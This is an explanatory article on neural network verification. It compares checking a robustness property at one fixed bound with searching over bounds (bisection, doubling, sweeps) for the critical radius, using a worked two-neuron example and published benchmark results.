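# Verifying a neural network at one fixed bound or searching over a sequence of bounds

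## What a bound is, and two ways of running a verifier

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods concerned with trying to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot prove this, because it covers a finite number of inputs and a region such as "every image within a small distance of this photograph" contains infinitely many.

The properties that engineers want to prove usually contain a number, called the bound. For example, an image classifier should keep its label as long as no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of the brightness scale, and a controller should keep a car clear of an obstacle for the next 20 time steps. Engineers can run a verifier (the program that does the proving) at one fixed bound to decide whether the property holds there, or run it at many bounds to look for the one where the property stops holding.

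### Networks, queries and answers

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), to the total. A neuron is active if the total is zero or more, in which case it outputs the total unchanged, and inactive if the total is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The whole network is a linear function for any one combination of active and inactive neurons, but the large number of possible combinations makes verification hard.

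Two hidden neurons are enough for an example that can serve throughout:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2

The centre is the input (0, 0), where y = 0. y must stay below 1 when x1 and x2 each change by at most ε, so the allowed inputs fill a square box of half-width ε. When both neurons are active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2ε. When only h1 is active, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2ε, and the same limit holds when only h2 is active. When both are inactive, y = 0. The true maximum of y over the box is therefore 2ε, reached along the whole edge where x1 = ε.

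A verification query is a pair of regions, which Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, write as an input region X and a region Y of undesired outputs. The verifier determines whether the network maps any input in X to an output in Y. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, X is the box from −0.3 to 0.3 in both coordinates and Y is y ≥ 1. The answer is "safe", because y never exceeds 0.6. At ε = 0.6, the input (0.6, 0) gives y = 1.2, so the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. Many tools print "unsat" for safe and "sat" for a counterexample, because the query describes the failure and "unsat" means that no input satisfies that description.

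A fixed-bound query sets the bound in advance, and the field's standard file format, VNN-LIB, suits it well. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that declares variables for the network's inputs and outputs and then lists inequalities on them. The radius ε has no variable of its own and appears only as literals, such as −0.3 and 0.3, so checking a radius of 0.31 requires another file. The annual competition of verifiers also uses fixed bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, and reports 3,618 instances. One set of traffic-sign benchmarks checks three images for each of three networks at radii 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. This makes 45 files and 45 separate instances, although the five for each network and image differ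 only in the radius.

The third possible answer is a timeout, which leaves the property undecided. Timeouts are common enough to matter. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the competition, on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 (about 5%) undecided. On one wide network for CIFAR-10 (a data set of small colour photographs) at radius 2/255, it left 14.33% undecided.

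*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It calls a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and its reports of a violation are always right. Given enough time, a complete verifier therefore either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may finish quickly but return "unknown".

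The two-neuron network shows how that happens. With ε = 0.3 again, a method that needs little computation might find a neuron range for each neuron separately, meaning an interval that contains all the neuron's possible values. Both h1 and h2 get the range from 0 to 0.6, so the method can only show that y is at most 1.2, and it returns "unknown". But h1 reaches 0.6 only when x2 = 0.3, and h2 only when x2 = −0.3, so no input makes both equal 0.6 and y never reaches 1.2. Complete verifiers eliminate this kind of overestimate by splitting the query into cases, a method called branch and bound.

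A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong results if its code has bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout and −150 for an incorrect result. Despite this penalty, Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one each for α,β-CROWN and the reachability tool CORA, 94 for NeuralSAT, and 955 for the new entrant Agate, whose developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, is unsound by design. It samples outputs, optimises from the promising samples, and reports safety if it finds no violation of the property, a verdict its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".

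### Which numbers can be the bound

The most familiar bound is the perturbation radius ε, which sets the size of the input region. Usually each coordinate may change independently by up to ε, as in the example, because this gives a box, which linear inequalities alone can describe. The radius can also measure changes other than pixel brightness, such as tiny shifts and rotations of a camera or changes of 5% to 40% in sensor readings from an aircraft component, as in two of the competition's benchmarks.

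Changing an output threshold c moves the edge of the forbidden region without changing the input region. With the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, the requirement "y stays below c" holds for every c above 0.6 and fails for every c at or below 0.6. In the competition's TLLVerifyBench, the input region is always the square from −2 to 2 in both coordinates, and the threshold is a random number. Some properties contain both kinds of bound. A benchmark on power grids has a perturbation size for the electrical load and a tolerance for how badly the network's proposed solution may violate the grid's constraints. Its proposers adjusted both by trying to break the property with a simple attack.

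Control engineers also use the level of a certificate function as a bound. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a system, and if that number keeps falling as the controller acts, the system settles down. The guarantee then applies to the states with V(x) < c. Changing the level c enlarges or shrinks the set of states to check, much like changing a radius.

The last kind of bound is the horizon k, the number of time steps over which a controller runs. At each step, the network's output changes the environment, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A query about k steps must cover k rounds of this loop, for example by unrolling it into k copies within one large query. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) analyzed a pendulum controller one step at a time and found a counterexample on the 51st step, after about half an hour. With a horizon of 50,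 the analysis would have correctly proved the controller safe for those 50 steps.

### Monotonicity

A box of radius 0.3 lies inside a box of radius 0.4 with the same centre, so any counterexample in the smaller box is also in the larger one. Safety at one radius therefore implies safety at every smaller radius. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it trivial that a property that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one. Every search over bounds relies on this, because an answer at one radius settles a range of other radii.

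The same reasoning covers most other bounds. If a second query's input region and forbidden region both lie inside those of the first, any counterexample to the second is also a counterexample to the first. Elsaleh and colleagues call the second query a refinement of the first. Lowering ε shrinks the input region. Raising the threshold c, rather than lowering it, shrinks the forbidden region, so safety at c implies safety at every larger c.

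Horizons need more care, because "safe for k steps" has two readings. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses separate notation for them. One formula states that a condition holds after exactly k steps. The other states that it holds at every step up to k, and is formed by joining the single-step formulas with "and". Removing terms from a true conjunction leaves it true, so "safe at all steps up to k" implies the same for any shorter horizon. But safety at exactly step k does not imply safety at earlier steps. For example, a car may drift out of its lane at step 3 and be back by step 5. A search that checked only exactly step 5 and then moved on to longer horizons would miss the violation at step 3.

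Monotonicity can also fail for perturbation radii if the property tolerates some misclassified inputs. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) allows a limited proportion of them within the radius. Misclassified inputs clustered near the centre make up a larger share of a small ball than of a big one, so a network could in principle fail at one radius and pass at a larger one. The paper still searches over radii by repeated halving, on the stated assumption that adversarial examples become more numerous as the radius grows. This is usually true but has not been rigorously proven.

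Even where monotonicity holds, it applies to whether the network is safe at each bound, not to whether a verifier can determine this. A verifier may time out at 0.40 and return "safe" at 0.45. If the verifier is sound, these results are consistent, and the second means the network is also safe at 0.40.

### The critical bound, and two different questions

Monotonicity means that the property changes from true to false only once as the radius grows. The value where this happens is the critical bound, ε*. Elsaleh and colleagues define it as an infimum:

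ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε violates the property }

Here x0 is the centre, and the bars denote the distance measure the property uses, so ε* is the distance from the centre to the nearest counterexample. The two-neuron network has a maximum output of 2ε, which must stay below 1, so ε* = 0.5. The critical bound itself is unsafe, because at ε = 0.5 the input (0.5, 0) gives y = 1. If the requirement were y ≤ 1, the radius 0.5 would be safe, but ε* would still be 0.5. If ε is fixed and the threshold varies instead, the critical threshold is 2ε. For a horizon, the critical bound is the first whole number k at which "safe at all steps up to k" fails (51 for the pendulum).

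On a real computer, the last few digits of ε* are not well defined. Solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every operation. This difference matters most at the critical bound. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input region, but it still earns full points if the network's output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss does not count against tools that answered "safe". For the two-neuron network, either answer would therefore be acceptable at any radius from 0.49995 up to 0.5.

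We can ask whether the property holds at a given bound, or at what bound it stops holding. The first question is the usual one. Robustness is generally reported as adversarial accuracy, which *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn) describes as depending on checking every input in a set against one limit on the perturbation. For instance, one CIFAR-10 network in the competition report has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255, meaning that the network classifies this share of the test images correctly and the verifier proved that it still does under any perturbation within that radius. This figure is easy to compare between networks, but it treats an image whose ε* is just above 2/255 the same as one whose ε* is ten times larger.

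The second question comes up when nobody has a reason to prefer one value. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The first is finding how far a steering network could wrongly turn the wheel if every pixel may be off by 5%, which is a critical threshold. The second is finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mistake a person for a stop sign, which is a critical radius. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest radius it can certify because the robustness of its models was unknown beforehand.

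With an incomplete verifier, the largest radius it can certify may depend more on the method than on the network. In the two-neuron example, the method with separate neuron ranges gives 4ε as the upper bound on y, so its proofs stop at 0.25, half the true ε*. The same can happen with horizons. Hosseini and colleagues analyze a small recurrent network whose output has to stay at or below 2. Their fast, approximate method gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps, so the proof fails at the third step. An exact analysis shows that the output is 0 at every step, so the network has no critical horizon.

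An incremental search is a series of queries about the same network at different bounds, each chosen using earlier answers. "Incremental verification" can also mean re-checking the same property after the network has changed. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) use the phrase this way in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, for networks that their developers have compressed or fine-tuned.

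## Deciding one fixed bound

Complete verifiers usually answer a fixed-bound query by branch and bound, splitting it into cases only where a cheap estimate is too coarse. (The "bound" in the method's name means the estimate, not the number in the property.)

### Branch and bound, step by step

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop used by α,β-CROWN and Marabou, two well-known verifiers. The verifier starts from the input box and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. These ranges give a margin estimate, which is never greater than the output's true distance from the forbidden region. If the estimate is positive, the property holds and the run ends.

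A negative estimate can mean that the property is false or that the estimate is too pessimistic. The verifier runs the real network on the input with the worst estimated output. If the real output violates the property, this input is a counterexample and the run ends. Otherwise, the verifier picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive and makes two smaller queries, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. The neuron is linear in both, so the estimate loses no precision on it. The verifier then repeats the procedure on each smaller query, and it has proved the property once no undecided queries remain.

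The queries form a tree, with the original query as its root. The loop always ends, because a network has finitely many neurons, and once a branch fixes every neuron's phase, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve exactly. But K neurons allow up to 2^K combinations of phases, so the choice of which neuron to split matters. According to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the usual rules score each neuron by how much splitting it would tighten the estimate and how strongly it affects the output, and the neuron with the highest score is split. A verifier can also split the input box, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes this impractical for images.

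In the two-neuron network, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2ε, so the estimate for y is 4ε, against a threshold of 1. At ε = 0.2 the estimate is 0.8, and the verifier proves the property at the root. At ε = 0.4 it needs five nodes:

1. At the root, the estimate is 1.6. The verifier tries the corner (0.4, 0.4), where h1 is largest, but the real output there is only 0.8. It splits h1.
2. With h1 inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 0.8. This case is safe.
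3. With h1 active, the ranges still allow 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The verifier splits h2.
4. With h1 active and h2 inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 0.8. This case is safe.
5. With both active, the verifier can add the two formulas before it computes a range. The x2 terms cancel, leaving y = 2·x1, which is at most 0.8. This case is safe too, and the proof is complete.

At ε = 0.5, the estimate at the root is 2, and the network's actual output at the corner (0.5, 0.5) is 1. That output violates the property, so the verifier stops after one node.

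Most modern verifiers use tighter estimates than these. A common one replaces the ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. When a neuron's total t lies between −2ε and 2ε, the line (t + 2ε)/2 is never below ReLU(t). Using this line for both neurons gives y ≤ x1 + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. The root then settles every radius below 1/3, compared with 1/4 for plain intervals.

### What a fixed bound saves

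All the ranges come from the input box, and a small box gives narrow ranges. A neuron is stable if its total keeps the same sign throughout the box. It never changes phase, so the verifier never has to split it. The example so far has no stable neurons because its centre, (0, 0), puts both totals at zero. If the centre is (1, 0) and ε = 0.3, both totals stay between 0.4 and 1.6. Both neurons are then active everywhere in the box, the network is y = 2·x1, and the verifier needs no splits. If the radius were a variable that could go up to 1, the ranges would have to cover totals from −1 to 3, and both neurons would be unstable again.

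Developers can also train networks for stability. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a method that encourages neurons to keep the same phase around each training input. At several radii, verifiers proved these networks robust on a larger share of inputs than they did for conventionally trained networks, and generally took less time.

A fixed threshold also saves work because the verifier does not need the exact maximum. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines a margin as the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. The network is robust if the smallest margin in the box is positive, so the verifier only has to determine its sign. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2, the true maximum of y is 0.4, but an upper bound of 0.8 is enough to verify a threshold of 1. Finding the exact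 maximum would take all five nodes, even at this small radius.

Despite these savings, deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given box remains NP-complete. Running the network quickly checks a proposed counterexample, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every such query in polynomial time. Li and colleagues report that, under the same assumption, settling for a smaller radius doesn't avoid the difficulty, because no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify any constant fraction of the true robust radius. Plain intervals reach half of ε* in the two-neuron network, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee half on every network.

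*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) examines mathematically whether only contrived networks are this hard to verify. In its model, an adversary picks a network and random noise then changes each coefficient. The problem stays hard, even when the noise level does not shrink as the network grows.

### Cost and distance from the critical bound

With plain intervals, a query on the two-neuron network takes one node at radii below 0.25, five from 0.25 up to 0.5, and one from 0.5 onwards. Queries just below the critical bound take more nodes than queries far from it on either side.

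Well below ε*, the true maximum is so far below the threshold that even a crude overestimate does not reach it. Closer to ε*, the gap is smaller, so the verifier has to split more to tighten the overestimate. In this tiny network the count jumps straight from one to five, but in a network with thousands of unstable neurons the tree can keep growing as the radius approaches ε*.

Above ε*, the verifier only has to find one bad input, and bad inputs quickly become common as ε grows. At ε = 0.5 they lie only on one edge of the box, so a random guess would almost certainly miss them. At ε = 0.6 they fill about 9% of the box, and at ε = 1 about 31%.

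The same pattern appears if the radius stays at 0.3 and the output threshold c varies. With an interval estimate of 1.2 and a true maximum of 0.6, the verifier proves the bound at the root for any c above 1.2, needs splits for c between 0.6 and 1.2, and finds a counterexample immediately for c at or below 0.6.

### Measurements on real networks

Several experiments show that verification gets harder as the radius grows. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change a limited number of pixels, proved 99.8% of its candidate queries when three pixels could change, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five, mostly with a limit of 1,800 seconds per query. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which covers networks with two-valued weights and activations, also finds that verifying the same network takes longer as the radius grows. At a given radius, verification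 is faster on networks trained to withstand larger perturbations. This fits the explanation above, since such training should move ε* further away.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) varies both ε, the maximum distance between the two inputs being compared, and the minimum network confidence at which the property applies. The inputs can lie anywhere in the input space. On one benchmark with ε = 0.001, the tool proved the property for every confidence threshold from 0.6 upwards. With ε = 0.01, it ran out of time or memory at thresholds of 0.8 and below. On another benchmark, also with ε = 0.001, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 raised the time from 182 to 6,742 seconds, and at 0.6 the tool timed out.

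In most such results, the true answer to a query that times out is unknown, and its radius could be just below ε* or well above it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by first computing ε* exactly with an optimisation solver and then setting the radius slightly below it. Every query in this group is therefore safe by a small margin. Of 31 such queries, with a limit of 600 seconds each, NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly, nnenum 24, and α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT 19 each.

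Some of the failures were wrong answers rather than timeouts. At 0.999 times ε*, several verifiers reported counterexamples that cannot exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false reports in their experiments to numerical tolerances. A fixed-bound query very close to the critical bound can therefore be unreliable as well as slow.

Bosman and colleagues come closest to scanning across ε* on the same network and image. They ran queries on three small networks for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, first at radii 0.02 apart and then 0.002 apart around the point where the answer changed. Each query had a one-hour time limit. Of 798 queries, 474 timed out, and timeouts were especially common where the answers went from safe to unsafe. The total overstates how hard a typical query is, because they deliberately took extra samples in this region.

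The expected drop in running time above ε* hardly appeared in that experiment. Most queries that should have been unsafe timed out, and only 36 returned a counterexample. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this is because they used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose optimisation solver that does not run adversarial attacks. Specialised verifiers often start with such an attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer and can show within seconds that a query is unsafe. The drop therefore depends partly on the verifier, and one that finds counterexamples only as a by-product of its proof may still be slow well above ε*.

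How researchers build benchmarks is further evidence that both sides have easy queries. Zhang and colleagues wanted problems that require splitting, so they ran a bisection search for each image over radii from 0 to 16/255. They raised the radius if plain branch and bound proved the property at the root, and lowered it if it found a counterexample there. They kept the first radius that needed more than one node, and over half of the resulting trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes.

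The OVAL21 benchmark, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), also gives each image its own radius. Its proposers argue that with one shared radius, some queries are easy for every tool and others too hard for any. They find a lower and an upper radius and pick the point two-thirds of the way from the lower to the upper. In the two-neuron network, interval proofs work up to 0.25 and counterexamples start at 0.5, so this rule would give about 0.42, a radius at which the verifier needs all five nodes.

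Averages over many images can hide the peak, because each image has its own ε*. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight complete verifiers on 79 networks at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. On ReLU networks for MNIST, α,β-CROWN averaged 96 seconds at radius 0.012 and 148 seconds over all nine radii. The corresponding averages for the CIFAR-10 networks were 814 and 783 seconds. These averages include only queries that at least one comparable tool solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. The best tool also depended on the radius. On the MNIST networks, Marabou solved far fewer queries than most other CPU-based tools at small radii, but matched or beat them at large ones.

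Queries can be difficult for reasons other than their distance from ε*. Troxell and colleagues also built safe queries around pairs of neurons that are individually unstable but can never both be inactive. An estimate that treats the neurons separately does not account for this constraint, much as intervals do not account for the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both reach their maximum. PyRAT solved all 14 of these queries and α,β-CROWN solved 13, but NeuralSAT solved only six and Marabou two. The number of unstable neurons does not predict difficulty by itself, since their share had little effect on timeouts when the output was sensitive to only a few input directions.

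### Two ways to speed up a single query

Plain branch and bound handles its cases in the order it created them. Zhang and colleagues built Oliva, which first checks the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It scores each undecided case by how many neurons the branch has already fixed and how negative the margin estimate is. A negative estimate deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real counterexample, because less of it can be due to approximation. One version of Oliva always follows the highest score. The other sometimes explores a less promising case, especially early on, in case the scores are misleading.

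They tested it on 690 problems from two MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The version that always follows the highest score solved 539, against 276 for plain branch and bound, 307 for α,β-CROWN and 343 for NeuralSAT. It was up to 80 times faster than plain branch and bound, but the median speedup was about 2.2 times, and in the worst case it was about 50 times slower.

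Oliva's gains came from unsafe queries. On safe queries it took about as long as plain branch and bound, as expected, since a proof has to cover every case regardless of order. In an incremental search, Oliva would therefore help mainly with the queries above ε*.

Ren and colleagues focus on the proofs instead. Along any branch of the tree, the margin estimate tends to improve as the verifier fixes more neurons, until at some depth it becomes positive and the branch is finished. Plain branch and bound computes an estimate at every depth. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once and searches for the depth where the estimate becomes positive.

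Suppose this happens after 20 splits. Plain branch and bound visits 21 nodes along the branch, from depth 0 to depth 20. The simpler version of BMiner tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then bisects between 16 and 32, making 11 visits in total. It still has to check the opposite phase of each of the 20 neurons, so it reduces the visits only along the branch. A second version predicts the right depth from how fast the estimate has been improving. In one problem, on branches 16 to 40 splits long, this version averaged 6.3 visits and the simpler one 11.2.

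The method relies on the estimate improving steadily. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it chooses new straight lines for its estimate at each node. For four of the five test networks, the estimate never got worse on at least 97% of branches; for the fifth, the figure was 72%. A worse estimate can slow verification but cannot make a proof wrong.

On 500 problems, the predicting version of BMiner cut α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. The best case was 44.7% faster and the worst was 16.7% slower. The simpler version saved only about 4%. BMiner helped most on trees with long branches and could slow verification on trees with almost no long branches.

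Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva on the same five networks that its developers had used, and the ranking changed. Oliva found 44 counterexamples and completed 284 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found seven counterexamples and completed 364 proofs, which put α,β-CROWN ahead overall. The predicting version of BMiner found 12 counterexamples and completed 373 proofs. Differences in hardware, settings and the choice of radii may each account for part of the reversal. The radii matter because the more queries a benchmark has above ε* rather than below it, the more it favours tools that are good at finding counterexamples over tools that are good at proofs.

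## Finding the largest safe bound by repeated queries

A fixed-bound query shows whether ε* lies above or below one radius. To locate ε*, engineers can run a series of queries and track two limits. The lower limit is the largest radius that the verifier has proved safe, and the upper limit is the smallest radius at which it has found a counterexample. ε* lies between them because the property changes from true to false only once as the radius grows. Each conclusive answer for a radius between the limits moves one of them.

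### Sweeps, bisection and doubling

An upward sweep starts at a small radius and adds a fixed step until the verifier finds a counterexample. It needs no upper limit in advance, but the number of queries grows in proportion to ε* divided by the step. This is acceptable when the bound has few possible values. In *FocusBranch*, for example, the radius is the number of pixels that may change, and most of the networks have results for three to six pixels. With those four candidates, a sweep needs at most four queries per image and bisection at most three.

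Bisection starts from a lower limit known to be safe and an upper limit known to be unsafe, and queries the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new lower limit if the answer is "safe" and the new upper limit if the answer is a counterexample. Each answer halves the gap, so the number of queries is

n = ⌈log2(w / δ)⌉

where w is the width of the starting interval, δ is the desired precision, and the brackets mean rounding up. Narrowing [0, 1] to a precision of 0.001 takes 10 queries. A sweep in steps of 0.001 could take 1,000.

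The formula assumes that ε* lies between the starting limits. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from 0 and 0.256 and never queries 0.256 itself. If a network were still safe at 0.256, every query would return "safe" and the search would end just below that limit. The resulting radius would be safe but might not be close to ε*.

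Doubling the radius avoids guessing the upper limit of the search. The search in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* starts at 0.01 and doubles the radius until the verifier fails to prove safety. It then bisects a fixed number of times between the last success, r, and the first failure, 2r. After m bisections the gap is r/2^m, so the error scales with the radius. Ten bisections locate a radius of 0.02 or 2 to within about 0.1% of its value.

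Some searches can find ε* exactly. Quantised networks store their inputs, weights and intermediate values as whole numbers, so the radius is a whole number too. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier for these networks and a search that combines a sweep with bisection. In the paper's experiments, the search queries radius 1, then 10, 20 and so on until it finds a counterexample, and then bisects the last interval until the two limits are consecutive whole numbers. If the largest safe radius is 9, the search queries 1, 10, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and ε* is exactly 10. With real-valued radii, there is always another radius between the limits, so the search has to stop at a chosen precision.

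The same procedures work for output thresholds. *Logic gate* networks compute with logic gates instead of weighted sums. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a bisection over their confidence threshold to find the lowest confidence at which predictions are robust to a given number of bit flips in each numerical feature. The resulting guarantee may not cover any inputs. On one data set, with four or five flips allowed, no valid input reached the confidence that the search returned.

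### What a search costs

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual queries:

T = t(ε1) + t(ε2) + … + t(εn)

The two-neuron network, with ε* = 0.5, shows why n alone doesn't predict T well. Searching [0, 1] to a precision of 1/16 takes log2(16) = 4 queries. With plain interval estimates, the first query, at 0.5, finds a counterexample in one node. The next three, at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, are safe and take five nodes each. The search ends after 16 nodes with ε* between 0.4375 and 0.5, whereas a single safe query takes one or five nodes.

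Other procedures reach the same final interval at different costs:

| Procedure | Radii, in order | Queries | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection of [0, 1] | 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 | 4 | 16 |
| Doubling from 1/16, then bisection | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.375, 0.4375 | 6 | 18 |
| Upward sweep in steps of 1/16 | 0.0625 up to 0.5 | 8 | 24 |
| Downward sweep in steps of 1/16 | 0.9375 down to 0.4375 | 9 | 13 |

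The downward sweep uses the most queries but the fewest nodes, because all its queries except the last are unsafe and an unsafe query takes only one node here. This advantage depends on a coarse precision and on a verifier that finds counterexamples quickly. At a precision of 1/1024, the downward sweep needs 517 nodes and the upward sweep 1,536, while bisection needs 46.

After k bisections, the next radius lies within w/2^(k+1) of ε*. The queries therefore approach the radii where the search trees are largest, and in a big network the last few can take most of the total time. By the formula for n, halving δ adds only one query, but that query often takes longer than any before it. Better estimates help mainly with the early queries. In the example, the straight-line estimate from the previous section settles the 0.25 query at the root and cuts the total from 16 nodes to 12, but the two safe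 queries nearest ε* still take five nodes each.

QVIP's results show how steeply query time can rise. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, with a limit of two hours per query, the tool answered 97% of queries at radius 2 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), 27.6% at radius 10 and 91.7% at radius 30. The answered queries took an average of 2 seconds at radius 2, 1,107 seconds at radius 10 and 222 seconds at radius 30. Zhang and colleagues counted the "robust" answers at each radius and found that QVIP answered the smallest share of queries around the radii where the answers changed from mostly "robust" to mostly not.

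They also used the tool on the same two networks, each with 64 hidden neurons, both to check fixed radii and to search for the largest safe radius. At each of six fixed radii from 2 to 30, it answered at least 94.8% of the queries on the 6-bit network and at least 90.7% on the 4-bit one. When it searched for the largest safe radius for each of 100 images, it finished 68 searches on the 6-bit network and 59 on the 4-bit one, and the finished searches took about 1,000 seconds each on average.

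The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the images differed and the two-hour limit covered one query in the first case and a whole search in the second. But some drop is likely even with a longer limit. Any fixed radius is far from ε* for many of the images, which makes those queries easy, while a search queries every image at radii close to its own ε*, where queries are hardest.

### Using counterexamples and handling timeouts

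Elsaleh and colleagues describe a bisection that uses each counterexample's distance from the centre. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the search lowers the upper limit to that distance, which may be smaller than the radius of the query. For example, if the two-neuron network is queried at 0.8 and the verifier returns the input (0.6, 0), which is 0.6 from the centre, the upper limit drops to 0.6 and the search skips the range between 0.6 and 0.8.

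How much this saves depends on where the verifier searches for counterexamples. A verifier that tries the corners of the box would return (0.8, 0.8), which is at the full distance of 0.8, so the upper limit would be no lower than in plain bisection. An attack that can stop anywhere in the box is more likely to find a closer input.

A timeout moves neither limit, because the queried radius could be on either side of ε*. Plain bisection would then query the same midpoint and time out again. Elsaleh and colleagues' search instead tries a point a quarter of the way up the gap. If that times out too, it tries three quarters, then one eighth, then seven eighths, moving towards the ends of the gap. Once a query succeeds, the search updates the limit and returns to the midpoint of the smaller gap.

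For example, suppose the limits are 0 and 1 and the verifier times out at 0.5. The search continues at 0.25. If that radius is safe, the gap becomes [0.25, 1] and the next query is at 0.625. The query at 0.5 used its full time limit, but the search has still raised the lower limit from 0 to 0.25.

This cannot help if the verifier times out across a whole band of radii around ε*. The lower limit then stays below the band, and the upper limit stays above it unless a counterexample from a larger query happens to lie inside the band. When its time runs out, the search returns an interval that is correct but wider than the target precision. More time may not narrow it enough. In the QVIP experiments, one fixed-bound query was still undecided after 24 hours.

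In practice, many searches run out of time before reaching the target precision. Elsaleh and colleagues used the Marabou verifier to search for the critical radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001, on a fully connected network from the verification competition. Only 160 searches reached that precision in time when queries reused no earlier work, compared with 185 when each query passed its conflicts to the next.

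Wrong answers are more harmful than timeouts because the search relies on every earlier answer. If a verifier wrongly reports a counterexample at 0.4 when ε* is 0.5, all later queries will be below 0.4 and the search will never correct the mistake. Running the network on the reported input catches this kind of error quickly. There is no equally quick check for a wrong "safe" answer, which would raise the lower limit above ε*. Several verifiers gave false answers at 0.999 times ε*, as the previous section described, so very fine precision may not be worthwhile even when there is time for it.

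### Certified lower limits

When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the search can try a smaller radius. Its upper limit is then a radius at which the verifier found no proof, and the network may still be safe there. The lower limit remains a valid guarantee. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls it a certified lower bound, as opposed to the exact radius that a complete verifier can find.

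On the two-neuron network, a bisection of [0, 1] using plain intervals, with no splitting or checking of real inputs, returns "unknown" at 0.5 and 0.25, then "safe" at 0.125 and 0.1875. It takes four nodes instead of 16 and ends with the interval from 0.1875 to 0.25, which does not contain ε* = 0.5. Engineers can get an interval that contains ε* by combining the certified lower limit with an upper limit from an adversarial attack.

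In their input-validation experiments, Liu and colleagues measured how much precision an incomplete verifier loses. They searched for the radii of 600 inputs to a small MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, using both complete and incomplete verification. A complete query took 11 seconds on average, so the eight halvings from 0.256 to 0.001 would take about a minute and a half per input. An incomplete query took less than a second. The incomplete search found radii between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, except for inputs where it returned zero. They could not make this comparison on a larger convolutional network because they had no exact radii even after several days of computation.

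Researchers often use certified radii to compare verifiers, since a larger certified radius on the same network and input means the verifier is more precise. Xiao and colleagues compared their tool, MaxLin, with CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin on the same five-layer convolutional network for MNIST. MaxLin's search starts at a radius of 0.005, at most doubles it after a success and at most halves it after a failure, and stops after 15 rounds. The average certified radius over ten images was 0.0129 with CNN-Cert, 0.0182 with Ti-Lin and 0.0271 with MaxLin.

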